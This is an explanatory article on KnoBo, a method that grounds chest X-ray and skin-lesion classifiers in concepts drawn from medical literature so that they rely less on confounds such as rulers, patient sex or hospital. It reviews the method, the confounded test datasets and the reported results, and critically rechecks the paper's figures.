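# KnoBo: Medical Knowledge as a Prior for Robust Image Classification

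## Why medical image classifiers fail on new patients and hospitals

KnoBo (Knowledge-enhanced Bottlenecks) is a method for classifying chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, introduced it in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, a spotlight paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. A KnoBo classifier labels an image by answering about 150 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there lung opacity?", that a language model has drawn from medical documents. The team claims that this makes the classifier more reliable on patients and hospitals unlike those it learned from. In tests that reversed a misleading pattern in the training data, KnoBo's accuracy was on average 32.4 percentage points higher than that of networks trained in the standard way.

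### Rulers and other shortcuts

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *From Adults to Children* (2026), a comparison of eight networks on children's X-rays, lists the usual sources as differences in scanners, imaging protocols, institutions, annotation practices and patient populations. Domain shift does the most harm when the model has learned the wrong patterns from its training data. The best-known example comes from dermatology.

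Doctors often place a ruler beside a lesion they believe is cancerous to record its size. In 2018, researchers at Stanford realised that their skin-lesion classifier was wrongly flagging images that contained rulers (Scheffler, 2024, *Training Medical AI with Knowledge, Not Shortcuts*). The ruler is a confound, a factor that is correlated with the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a confound instead of signs of the disease.

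Networks can learn to rely on even a weak association. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) estimates that some sort of measuring tool appeared in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones in ISIC, a public collection of skin images. Two networks trained on the collection learned to exploit this difference.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested how scale bars affect a commercial melanoma classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. They took images of 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) and digitally added scale bars of six designs, leaving the lesions themselves unchanged. Without a bar, the program correctly cleared 87.9% of the harmless moles. With four of the six designs, that share fell to between 43.9% and 0%, where 0% means the program called every harmless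 mole a melanoma. Its detection of real melanomas did not change significantly.

*CAMEO* (2026) describes an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which skin classifiers stayed accurate after the researchers removed the lesion from the images, leaving rulers, ink markings, hair and frame borders as the evidence. CAMEO's developers had to mask out a ruler that recurs in the upper-right corner of images in HAM10000, a dataset also used to test KnoBo.

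*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, cautions that a spurious correlation can exist in the data without any model using it. Likewise, a network's internal numbers may encode the scanner, the hospital or the patient's sex without its diagnosis depending on that information. Showing that a model relies on a cue requires changing the cue and checking whether the predictions change, as Winkler and colleagues did.

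Evidence for chest X-rays is often less direct. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes two networks trained on CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, and tested on MIMIC-CXR, a Boston one. For collapsed lungs, heat maps of the image regions behind the predictions showed that one network concentrated on the upper right lung. That fits where cases caused by medical treatment tend to appear in CheXpert, but the pattern failed on the Boston patients. The other network used a wider area and transferred more reliably. Heat maps only suggest a cause, but *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) attributes the difficulty of moving X-ray models between institutions to shortcuts that models learn from how hospitals acquire images and select patients.

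### Yatskar's comparison with medical school

Yatskar told Scheffler that "neural networks easily overfit on spurious correlations," meaning that they fit accidental patterns in their training data too closely. The usual procedure, Yatskar said, is to give the system a lot of data and let it learn the rest. Physicians, by contrast, spend years with textbooks and in classrooms before their main clinical training, and "we're trying to mirror that process," Yatskar said. KnoBo uses documents to determine what to look for, then learns to recognise those things from example images.

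KnoBo is only loosely comparable to a medical student. A student also learns why a sign points to a disease and when it can mislead. KnoBo gets a list of questions from its documents and uses a language model to set a preference for whether each answer should count for or against a diagnosis.

Yatskar hopes the work will get help to people who would otherwise go without it because too few qualified people are available; the article cites a projected shortage of 80,000 physicians in the United States by 2036. The article overstates the research in one place, where Scheffler credits KnoBo with better accuracy than the best existing models at tasks like identifying COVID patients from X-rays. On the paper's own COVID dataset, with no pattern reversed, KnoBo scored 88.0% and a conventionally trained network scored 96.5%.

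### From features to concepts

A modern image classifier has two parts. The backbone is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. A final layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum. Developers usually start with a backbone pretrained on a large collection of other images. They can freeze it and train only the final layer, which gives a linear probe, or they can fine-tune it by continuing to adjust its weights for the new task.

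Either way, the features have no names. If one of them responds to rulers, its weight looks like any other weight.

A concept bottleneck model first scores human-readable concepts in an image and then predicts the label from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave this older idea its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One function, *g*, turns the image *x* into a list of concept scores, and a second function, *f*, turns the scores into a prediction, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). In KnoBo, *f* is a single linear layer, so its weights show how much a concept such as "lung opacity" counts towards each diagnosis.

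Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-ray examples labeled by arthritis severity. Radiologists had graded ten concepts for each knee, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Its typical error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. The design also let the researchers correct the model's concept scores, and replacing just two of them with the radiologists' values reduced the error to about 0.3.

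"Concept Bottleneck Models" also tested a confound, which is more relevant to KnoBo. The experiment cut birds out of photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, then shuffled the pairing for the test. An ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the best bottleneck models. The paper's proposed explanation is that many species share a concept such as wing colour, so the concept appears against many backgrounds during training and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them. On the original photographs, the ordinary network did better, with 17.5% errors against 19.9% for the best bottleneck model.

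Koh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a bottleneck model more robust, since the result depends on which concepts the model uses and on the type of distribution shift. Bottleneck models also assume that their concepts are complete. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, formally defines this assumption as the label being independent of the image given the concept scores. If the concepts leave out something relevant to the diagnosis, the model either loses that information or encodes it in the concept scores, which then no longer measure the concepts they are named for.

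The choice of concepts therefore matters a great deal, and in 2020 experts had to choose and label them by hand. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, an earlier method from the same Pennsylvania group. In LaBo, the language model GPT-3 writes candidate concepts, and an algorithm selects a varied subset that helps tell the classes apart. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, then scores the concepts, and a linear layer turns the scores into a label.

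### Do networks lack a prior for medical images?

The KnoBo paper uses medical knowledge in the bottleneck as a prior, an assumption built into a model before it sees the training labels. If every malignant lesion in a training set came from Vienna and every benign one from Barcelona, the rules "looks malignant" and "looks like a Vienna image" would fit the labels equally well, and more images of the same kind would not separate them. A preference for one rule over the other would have to come from outside the labels, such as from the network's design, its pretraining or knowledge that someone writes in.

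Yang and colleagues hypothesise that the architecture of current backbones helps too little with medical images. Earlier research had found that an image network's architecture favours some patterns over others, which makes the network useful even when its weights are random. They tested whether this holds for medical images with two untrained backbones: ConvNext-L, which slides small filters across the image, and ViT-L/14, a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. They froze both, extracted 768 features from each image and trained a linear classifier on them. For comparison, they shrank each image to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels and trained the same kind of classifier on the first 768 of the 784 brightness values.

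Yang and colleagues ran the comparison on five datasets of natural photographs, five of X-rays and five of skin lesions. The table gives the average accuracies they report, in per cent, and two recalculated columns that each leave out one dataset.

| Input to the linear classifier | Natural photographs | X-rays | X-rays without Pneumonia | Skin lesions | Skin lesions without UWaterloo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
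| 768 pixel values | 16.0 | 53.2 | 47.1 | 61.6 | 59.5 |
| Untrained ConvNext-L | 20.5 | 47.6 | 43.9 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| Untrained ViT-L/14 | 30.7 | 50.6 | 46.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |

On natural photographs, the untrained transformer reaches nearly twice the accuracy of raw pixels. On X-rays, both networks do worse than pixels, and on skin lesions the transformer only matches them. The paper concludes in its main text that pixels outperform the networks on both kinds of medical image, but its appendix describes pixels and the transformer as comparable on skin lesions.

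The skin result does not hold up well. One of the five datasets, UWaterloo, has 20 test images. Pixels got 14 of them right and each untrained network got 10, so four images account for a 20-point gap on that dataset and a four-point gap in the average. Someone flipping a coin would get 14 or more right about 6% of the time. Without UWaterloo, the transformer leads pixels by 63.0% to 59.5%. (The paper's skin averages for the two networks are also slightly too high: the individual scores come to 60.4% for the transformer and 55.2% for ConvNext-L. The correction changes no ranking.)

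The X-ray result is stronger but depends heavily on one dataset. Pixels beat the transformer by ten points on Pneumonia, which has 624 test images, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. On the other four datasets, the two are nearly level, at 47.1% and 46.4%. On one of those four, VinDr-CXR, all three methods scored exactly 20.0%. ConvNext-L trails pixels on X-rays with or without Pneumonia. Overall, the results show that the large advantage untrained networks have on natural photographs shrinks on skin lesions and disappears on X-rays, which is a weaker finding than the paper's.

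Results from untrained networks may also apply to the trained networks people use. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) reports that, across many image datasets, the performance of classifiers built on random networks reflected that of fully trained ones. But pretraining can improve performance considerably. Yang and colleagues also ran linear probes on the same medical datasets with OpenCLIP, a backbone pretrained on general images from the web, and these averaged 61.8% on X-rays and 81.2% on skin lesions, well above the results from pixels. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) finds that models with fewer built-in assumptions gain more from pretraining, so a ranking of untrained networks may not carry over to trained ones.

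The KnoBo team's point that there is no prior for medical images should be limited to classification. *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction* (Arridge, Denker and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that use untrained convolutional networks to reconstruct CT images from a single measurement, with no training set. These methods work because of the assumptions built into the architecture, but assumptions that help restore a clean scan may not help tell one disease from another.

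The experiment contains no domain shift, which is the most serious gap between it and the argument. The ten medical datasets used random splits, so the training and test images came from the same sources and the same mix of patients. Features that encode the hospital could therefore score well but fail at another hospital, and low-scoring features could be more stable.

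## How to build a classifier that reasons from medical documents

A KnoBo classifier consists of a list of concepts, a set of grounding functions that estimate whether each concept is present in an image, and a linear layer that turns those estimates into a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues write the goal as a sum of three terms:

log P(*y*, *C*, *θ* | *I*) = log P(*C*) + log P(*θ*) + log P(*y* | *I*, *C*, *θ*)

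Here *I* is the image, *y* its label, *C* the list of concepts and *θ* the weights of the linear layer. The first term is the structure prior, which favours some lists over others. The second is the parameter prior, which does the same for the weights. The third measures how well the classifier predicts the labels. Searching over all lists and weights together is intractable, so the team chooses the concepts first and then fits the weights. The team doesn't calculate P(*C*), but treats a list as plausible if a language model produces it from medical documents. The formula is therefore more a plan for the method than an objective the program maximises.

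The team compares versions of KnoBo by what it calls overall accuracy. For datasets with a built-in confound, it averages in-domain accuracy (on images where the confound goes with the diagnosis as it did in training) and reversed-test accuracy (on images where that link is reversed). It then averages the result with the accuracy on ordinary datasets, which have no built-in confound. The complete method reaches 73.7% on X-rays and 78.2% on skin lesions.

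The reversed tests make up only a quarter of this figure, so a change that matters a great deal there can look small. The team also ran each method only once per dataset, which makes differences of a few tenths of a point hard to interpret. (The paper's individual skin results in fact average out to an overall accuracy of 78.5%. The comparisons below use the published 78.2%.)

### Choosing the concepts

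The search for concepts starts from the names of the conditions the classifier must recognise, such as atelectasis. The team split 5.5 million articles from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, into 156.9 million snippets, and the program searches these for each name. BM25, a standard text-search formula, ranks the snippets by how well their words match the query, with more weight on rare words. The program then sends the ten best snippets to GPT-4.

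The prompt tells GPT-4 to act as an experienced radiologist or dermatologist and to turn the snippets into yes-or-no questions. The questions have to be concise, reusable across cases and answerable from the image alone, and they must not contain the name of the disease. GPT-4 also has to give the sentence each question is based on, and it can skip a query if the snippets contain nothing useful. For example, one snippet reported that doctors had diagnosed atelectasis when a scan showed lung collapse, and GPT-4 turned this into "Is there lung collapse?" Each new question is then used as a query to retrieve more snippets, and the loop continues until the list of questions is long enough.

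Every question comes with a source sentence, so a doctor can check where the question came from. In the version built from textbooks, for example, the question "Does the lesion have a waxy appearance?" comes from an exam guide's description of seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth.

The rule against naming the disease still allows concepts that restate the diagnosis in everyday words. Atelectasis is the collapse of all or part of a lung, so "Is there lung collapse?" is the same question as whether the patient has atelectasis. Similarly, cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart, and its concepts include "Is there an enlarged cardiac silhouette?" For labels like these, the bottleneck contains a second detector for the condition as well as detectors for signs of it.

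A question enters the list only if it passes three filters, with GPT-4 again as the judge:

- It must differ from the questions already on the list.
- It must be visually identifiable from the image.
- The collection of images and reports used in the next step must contain enough positive and negative examples of it.

The team aimed for 200 concepts per list but settled on 150 because some concepts had too few usable reports. They kept the concepts that the grounding functions could recognise most accurately, which favours signs that are easy to recognise but not necessarily the most important for a diagnosis.

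KnoBo uses one list of concepts for all X-ray datasets and another for all skin datasets, and neither list depends on the training images. LaBo, the group's earlier method, selects concepts separately for each dataset using its training images, so a confound in those images can influence which concepts it selects.

The team also built lists from three other collections and one from GPT-4 without any documents. One of the collections comes from StatPearls, which Scheffler describes as an online company that provides practice exam questions for medical practitioners. Scheffler names textbooks, PubMed and StatPearls together as the knowledge given to the system, but each list in the comparison comes from a single source.

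| Source of concepts | Snippets | Overall accuracy, X-rays (%) | Overall accuracy, skin lesions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 156.9 million | 73.7 | 78.2 |
| StatPearls | 301,200 | 72.7 | 78.1 |
| Wikipedia | 29.9 million | 72.8 | 77.8 |
| 18 textbooks | 125,800 | 72.4 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4 without documents | none | 72.9 | 77.7 |

KnoBo's default document source is PubMed, and textbooks came last on X-rays. The paper concludes that lists built from documents perform better than lists GPT-4 writes without them. This is true of all four document collections on skin lesions, but only of PubMed on X-rays. PubMed's lead over GPT-4 alone is also small, at 0.8 points on X-rays and 0.5 on skin lesions, and the skin lesion lead comes entirely from the ordinary datasets. On the confounded skin datasets, GPT-4 alone scored highest, with 78.4% against PubMed's 78.3%.

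According to the abstract, PubMed also produces the most diverse concepts. The team measures diversity by turning each question into a vector and averaging how far apart the vectors point. PubMed has the highest score on X-rays (0.619, against 0.542 for GPT-4 alone) but the lowest of the four document collections on skin lesions (0.341). Overall, being able to trace each question to a source seems to be a stronger reason for using documents than accuracy is.

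### Teaching the model to recognise each concept

KnoBo learns to answer its questions by training on images that come with written descriptions. For X-rays, it uses MIMIC-CXR, a dataset of 377,110 images with radiologists' reports.

For each concept, the program selects the 1,000 reports whose text is most similar to the concept's question, which are likely to mention the concept, and 1,000 random reports, most of which probably do not. It then asks Flan-T5-XXL, an open language model from Google, whether each report contains the concept, and labels the report "Yes" or "No" depending on which the model rates as the more probable next word. Labelling with GPT-4 costs more and made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 73.1% on X-rays and 78.6% on skin lesions with GPT-4's labels.

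The labels describe the reports, which don't perfectly describe the images. If a radiologist sees a sign but leaves it out of the report, the image can become a negative example for that sign.

The grounding function for a concept is a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is. It multiplies each of the image's features by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

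*g*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*·*w*))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88% and a sum of −2 gives 12%. With 150 concepts, the final layer receives 150 probabilities for each image.

The team trained a backbone to extract the features, starting from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, which has one network for images and one for text. Each network produces a vector, and training pushes the vectors of a matching image and text closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. The team continued this training on 243,334 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They first used GPT-4 to reduce each accompanying report to short findings such as "normal heart size", which gave 953,000 image-text pairs.

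Using short findings instead of full reports raised the model's accuracy from 45.7% to 56.5% when it classified X-rays only by matching them to text. It did not help a linear probe on the same features, which scored 73.8% with short findings and 74.3% with full reports. This suggests that the short findings mostly improved the match between images and text, whereas KnoBo's grounding functions use only the image features.

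Hugging Face's *Model Card for WhyXrayCLIP*, which covers the released X-ray backbone, reports that training converged quickly. The developers suspect that the model may have taken shortcuts, such as telling patients apart instead of diseases. The grounding functions use this model's features, so they could have the same problem.

No dataset paired skin images with written reports, so Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, describe 56,590 images from ISIC that do not appear in the test datasets. KnoBo learned its skin concepts from these descriptions, and the team attributes its weaker results on ordinary skin datasets to their small number and lower quality. One sample description gives a lesion's diameter as about 2.7 mm, which GPT-4V estimated from the scale in the picture. A grounding function trained on such descriptions could learn to respond to the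 scale, much as the earlier skin classifiers responded to rulers.

LaBo uses the similarity between CLIP's image and text vectors as the concept score instead of grounding functions. Doing the same in KnoBo lowered overall accuracy from 73.7% to 69.9% on X-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4% on skin lesions. Most of the drop on skin lesions came from the ordinary datasets, where accuracy fell from 78.1% to 70.2%. Training a classifier for each concept is worth the effort here, although the paper predicts that better medical models will make this step simpler.

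The grounding functions need few examples. With 100 reports per concept instead of 2,000, overall accuracy on X-rays was still 72.1%, and with 250 it was 72.9%. The paper takes this as a sign that KnoBo is not "data-hungry" and could work for rarer types of image. But the backbone had already learned from hundreds of thousands of image-text pairs, which would not be available for a rare type of scan. The paper acknowledges in its limitations that the need for paired images and text restricts KnoBo's use for rare conditions.

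Another experiment varied the number of concepts from 15 to 135, choosing them at random, and compared KnoBo with a linear probe that used the same number of randomly chosen features. KnoBo did better at every size, which the paper interprets as evidence that concept scores carry a better prior than unnamed features. But the comparison is not quite even, because each concept score is a weighted sum of all the backbone's features, with weights learned from up to 2,000 labelled reports, while the linear probe uses only 15 to 135 of the raw features.

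### Setting the final weights

The final layer has one weight for each pair of concept and label, so a task with two labels has 300 weights. If the team fitted these weights to the training labels alone, a confound could still distort them. For instance, if most of the sick patients in the training data were old, a sign of age could receive a large weight.

The parameter prior is meant to prevent this. A language model fills in a table with +1 where a concept should count towards a label and −1 where it should count against it. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

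total loss = cross-entropy + average of |tanh(*w*) − *s*|

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. In the second part, *w* is a weight, *s* is its preferred sign, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose that a layer has only three weights, 0.8, −0.2 and 0.5, and that the preferred signs are plus, minus and minus.

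| Weight | Preferred sign | tanh(weight) | Distance from preferred sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| −0.2 | −1 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.46 | 1.46 |

The prior loss is the average distance, about 0.87. Changing the third weight to −0.5 gives it the preferred sign and reduces its distance to 0.54, which lowers the prior loss to about 0.56.

The penalty also applies to weights that already have the right sign. The second weight, −0.2, still adds 0.80 because it is small. Since tanh never reaches 1 or −1, the loss always falls when a weight moves further in its preferred direction. On its own, the prior would push the layer towards weights of similar size, so that every concept counts about equally. The table also has no zeros, so the language model must assign a sign even to a concept unrelated to the disease.

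The penalty only weakly corrects a weight that a confound has already pushed far in the wrong direction. The size of its gradient is proportional to 1 − tanh²(*w*), which is 1 for a weight of 0, 0.79 for a weight of 0.5 and only about 0.01 for a weight of 3. Cross-entropy can therefore keep a large weight at the wrong sign if the training labels strongly favour that sign. The prior probably has most of its effect early in training, when weights are usually still close to zero.

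Removing the parameter prior lowers overall accuracy on X-rays by two points, to 71.7%, and leaves it practically unchanged on skin lesions, at 78.1%. On X-rays, in-domain accuracy rises from 89.7% to 91.6%, but reversed-test accuracy falls from 58.8% to 48.1%. One would expect this if the prior stops the final layer from fitting the training data as closely as it otherwise could.

### Inspecting the concepts and weights

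Two medical students rated 30 randomly chosen concepts from each source for each type of image, 300 in total. They scored each concept from 1 to 4 for its relevance to diagnosis and for whether someone could verify it from the image. Average relevance was high for every source, between 3.67 and 3.93, but verifiability was lower, between 2.70 and 3.33.

Like the accuracy results, the ratings give little reason to prefer documents over GPT-4 as a source of concepts. GPT-4's own X-ray concepts scored 3.83 for relevance and 3.03 for verifiability, compared with 3.70 and 2.77 for PubMed's. For skin lesions, GPT-4's own concepts had the highest relevance score of any source, although PubMed's were rated easier to verify (3.20 against 3.00). With two raters and 30 concepts per list, small differences may not mean much.

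The students rejected two kinds of concepts that GPT-4 was supposed to filter out. Some were repetitive. For example, one X-ray question is about ground-glass opacity (a hazy patch in the lung), and another is about ground-glass opacity in both lungs. Others would require several images taken over time, such as "Can worsening consolidation be observed?" and "Is there any change in the size of the lesion over time?" The students also marked some concepts as irrelevant, including two about a lesion's location on the body, which is one of the confounds in the team's tests.

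Repeated questions make the final layer harder to interpret. If three questions about irregular borders differ only in wording, the layer can divide the weight among them, and each will look less important than the sign is. A question that no single image can answer, such as one about change over time, is a bigger problem because its grounding function still produces a probability, even though that probability can't measure the change.

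A user can inspect the weights, and the paper lists the three highest-weighted concepts for several conditions. For cardiomegaly, all three concern heart size, as they should. The list for melanocytic nevi, or ordinary moles, is less convincing. Its second concept is "Does the lesion have an asymmetric disposition?", yet asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma. The paper describes the top concepts as essential features that doctors use, which does not fit this case. An ordinary network could have learned the same odd association, but it would have been much harder to find.

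Anyone can repeat these checks using the concept lists, dataset splits, trained grounding functions and training code that Yang and colleagues released on GitHub, although users may have to download the images from their original sources. The team later added the code for generating concepts and labelling reports, which by default uses 1,000 reports per concept, half the number in the paper. The two backbones, WhyXrayCLIP and WhyLesionCLIP, are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The X-ray model's documentation rules out clinical use, and the paper warns against using any of these systems for direct diagnosis without randomised trials supporting their efficacy.

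## How KnoBo was tested and what it scored

Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on 20 datasets, ten of X-rays and ten of skin lesions. In five datasets of each kind, they planted a confound in the training data and reversed it in the test data. The other ten are ordinary datasets that they split at random.

### How a reversed test works

One of the confounded datasets, NIH-sex, uses chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier has to tell atelectasis from effusion, which is fluid around the lung. In the 3,000 training images, all the patients with one diagnosis are men and all the patients with the other are women. The 1,000 test images reverse this pairing.

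A classifier that relied only on the patient's sex would score 100% on the training images and 0% on the test images. Guessing would score 50%, because the two diagnoses are equally common in the test set. A classifier that used only signs of disease would do about equally well on both pairings.

As in the earlier example of Vienna and Barcelona, the training labels fit both rules, so only a prior can favour the signs of disease. The validation images, which the team uses to choose the best version of each model, have the same pairing as the training images, so they can't expose a shortcut either. (In-domain accuracy is the accuracy on these validation images, which makes it slightly flattering for every method.)

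This design also rules out a common remedy. If the training data include at least a few women with atelectasis, developers can repeat those images until sex no longer predicts the diagnosis. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tested this remedy on a similar task, detecting effusion in CheXpert images with sex as the confound. In the training data, 95% of the images followed the misleading pattern and 5% went against it. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 50%. On test images with the pattern reversed, an ordinary network scored 46%. Repeating the rare training images raised this to 84%.

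KnoBo's confounded datasets contain none of the rare combinations, so rebalancing has no examples to repeat. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls this a perfect spurious correlation. Real hospital data will usually include some of these combinations, and Müller and Berens's result suggests that a developer who knows the confound should try rebalancing first. KnoBo's advantage is that developers don't need to know the confound in advance.

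### The datasets

The confounded datasets each have two labels and two groups of images. The table lists the labels and groups in no particular order.

| Dataset | Labels | Confound | Reversed test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-sex | Atelectasis, effusion | Male, female | 1,000 |
| NIH-age | No finding, findings | 30 or younger, 60 or older | 500 |
| NIH-position | Atelectasis, effusion | Standing, lying down | 300 |
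| CheXpert-race | No finding, findings | White, Black | 500 |
| NIH-CheXpert | Atelectasis, effusion | NIH image, CheXpert image | 1,000 |
| ISIC-sex | Benign, malignant | Male, female | 300 |
| ISIC-age | Benign, malignant | 30 or younger, 70 or older | 300 |
| ISIC-site | Benign, malignant | Head, extremities | 600 |
| ISIC-colour | Benign, malignant | Light skin, dark skin | 260 |
| ISIC-hospital | Benign, malignant | Barcelona, Vienna | 280 |

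The ordinary X-ray datasets are Pneumonia, COVID-QU, NIH-CXR, Open-i and VinDr-CXR. The ordinary skin datasets are HAM10000, BCN20000, PAD-UFES-20, Melanoma and UWaterloo. They have between two and seven labels each.

### Accuracy on the confounded datasets

The two most relevant of the team's comparisons are with a ViT-L/14 transformer, which the team trained on medical images and text and then fine-tuned on each dataset, and with a linear probe on the same medical backbone. The probe is the closer comparison because, like KnoBo, it uses frozen features. Each cell in the next table gives in-domain accuracy followed by reversed-test accuracy, in per cent.

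| Dataset | Fine-tuned ViT-L/14 | Linear probe | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-sex | 97.0 / 30.9 | 94.2 / 46.7 | 88.6 / 78.6 |
| NIH-age | 97.4 / 3.2 | 95.0 / 11.4 | 88.8 / 38.8 |
| NIH-position | 99.7 / 2.7 | 99.3 / 17.0 | 95.7 / 45.3 |
| CheXpert-race | 89.4 / 48.2 | 87.8 / 71.4 | 84.0 / 79.0 |
| NIH-CheXpert | 99.9 / 0.1 | 99.6 / 6.8 | 91.6 / 52.3 |
| **X-ray average** | 96.7 / 17.0 | 95.2 / 30.7 | 89.7 / 58.8 |
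| ISIC-sex | 92.0 / 69.0 | 86.0 / 69.7 | 84.0 / 79.7 |
| ISIC-age | 95.0 / 61.3 | 92.7 / 60.7 | 88.0 / 67.7 |
| ISIC-site | 94.8 / 38.3 | 90.2 / 37.2 | 80.7 / 58.8 |
| ISIC-colour | 96.9 / 59.2 | 90.8 / 65.8 | 89.2 / 75.8 |
| ISIC-hospital | 99.2 / 10.0 | 100.0 / 27.1 | 88.2 / 77.5 |
| **Skin average, as published** | 95.6 / 47.6 | 91.9 / 52.1 | 86.0 / 70.5 |

On every dataset, KnoBo has the highest reversed-test accuracy of the three methods and the lowest in-domain accuracy. On NIH-CheXpert, the fine-tuned transformer got one reversed-test image in 1,000 right, which is close to what a classifier relying only on the confound would score. Yang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned networks do worse than linear probes on reversed tests because they have more parameters with which to fit the confound.

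On NIH-sex, the transformer got 309 of the 1,000 reversed test images right, the linear probe 467 and KnoBo 786. When the pairing changed, KnoBo's accuracy fell by ten points and the transformer's by 66, so the patient's sex influenced KnoBo's answers, but far less than it influenced the transformer's.

KnoBo's largest gain over the transformer is on ISIC-hospital, where KnoBo got 217 of 280 images right and the transformer got 28. This 67.5-point gain accounts for a large part of KnoBo's advantage on skin lesions. On the other four skin datasets, its average gain is 13.6 points.

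On NIH-age, KnoBo got 194 of 500 images right and the transformer only 16, but guessing would get about 250. KnoBo therefore still follows the confound on this dataset. It also scored below 50% on NIH-position, with 136 of 300 right. Guessing would do that badly about 6% of the time, so it isn't certain that KnoBo is worse than guessing there. But its accuracy was 50 points higher when position was paired with diagnosis as in training, so it almost certainly relies on position.

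One possible reason is that some confounds change the answers to medical questions. Age affects how the heart and lungs look. Patients who can't stand have their X-rays taken from front to back, which makes the heart appear larger. An accurate answer to "Is there an enlarged cardiac silhouette?" would contain some information about the patient's position, and the final layer could use it. Limiting a classifier to medically relevant questions doesn't remove this kind of confound.

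Scheffler explains the experiment using the race test, which is one of the milder ones. Yue Yang told Scheffler that earlier methods "fail catastrophically" on reversed data, which is true of several of the datasets. On CheXpert-race, the transformer falls to about the level of guessing, but the linear probe still scores 71.4%, compared with KnoBo's 79.0%.

Suppose that a classifier relies only on the confound for some share of images and only on signs of disease for the rest, and that it recognises those signs equally well under both pairings. The gap between its in-domain and reversed-test accuracy would then equal the share classified by the confound. On X-rays, that share would be about 80% for the transformer and 31% for KnoBo. On the remaining images, the transformer would be right 84% of the time and KnoBo 85%. Real classifiers use all the evidence in every image, so these numbers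 are only a rough guide. They suggest that KnoBo does better mainly because it follows the confound less often, and that it is not much better at recognising disease.

### What the 32.4% measures

The paper's headline figure is the average of KnoBo's two gains over the fine-tuned transformer on reversed tests, 41.8 percentage points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin lesions. Scheffler describes it as "32.4% greater accuracy" on confounded data, which could suggest a general improvement. When the confound was paired with the diagnosis as in training, KnoBo was less accurate than the transformer, by 7.0 points on X-rays and 9.6 on skin lesions. The transformer's near-perfect in-domain scores depend partly on a confound that reveals the diagnosis, so KnoBo's lower accuracy there isn't entirely a loss.

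The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. The abstract's figure for the gain over "fine-tuned models" uses only the transformer. The team also fine-tuned DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network, which did somewhat better than the transformer on the reversed tests, scoring 20.9% on X-rays and 50.3% on skin lesions. KnoBo's average gain is about 29 points over DenseNet and about 23 over the linear probe.

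A reversed test is also a worst case. In most hospitals, a confound such as the patient's sex is more likely to be uninformative than to predict the wrong label every time. Averaging in-domain and reversed-test accuracy estimates accuracy when the confound is uninformative, because it is equivalent to testing on an equal mix of the two pairings. By this measure, KnoBo scores 74.3% on X-rays and the transformer 56.8%. On skin lesions, the published averages are 78.3% and 71.6%. The mean gain is about 12 points, still substantial but much smaller than 32.4. On ISIC-age, the transformer is slightly ahead, with 78.2% against 77.8%.

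### Do the figures hold up?

KnoBo's five reversed-test scores on skin lesions average 71.9%, but the paper's summary gives the average as 70.5%. The summary's 14.1-point gap between in-domain and reversed-test accuracy is consistent with 71.9% (86.0 minus 71.9), but its combined average of 78.3% is consistent with 70.5%.

The mismatch appears in the first version by Yang and colleagues, from May 2024, and remains in the revised version of November 2024 and the conference proceedings. If the individual scores are correct, the paper understates both KnoBo's gain on skin lesions, which would be 24.3 points instead of 22.9, and the headline figure, which would be 33.1 instead of 32.4. The other averages in the table above agree with the individual scores.

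Sampling error matters more than this slip for some of the comparisons. If a classifier's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* random test images has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For an accuracy of 70% on 300 images, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so a score could be off by five points in either direction. The gains on NIH-sex and ISIC-hospital are far too large to be explained by sampling error. KnoBo's 6.4-point lead over the transformer on ISIC-age is less certain, because the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points if the two scores are treated as independent.

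The formula doesn't cover differences between training runs, such as those due to random starting weights. Yang and colleagues ran each method once per dataset and said that repeating the runs would be "computationally wasteful". They argue that reporting results for many datasets individually gives enough evidence about the variance. Only their plots of accuracy against the number of concepts or features have error bars.

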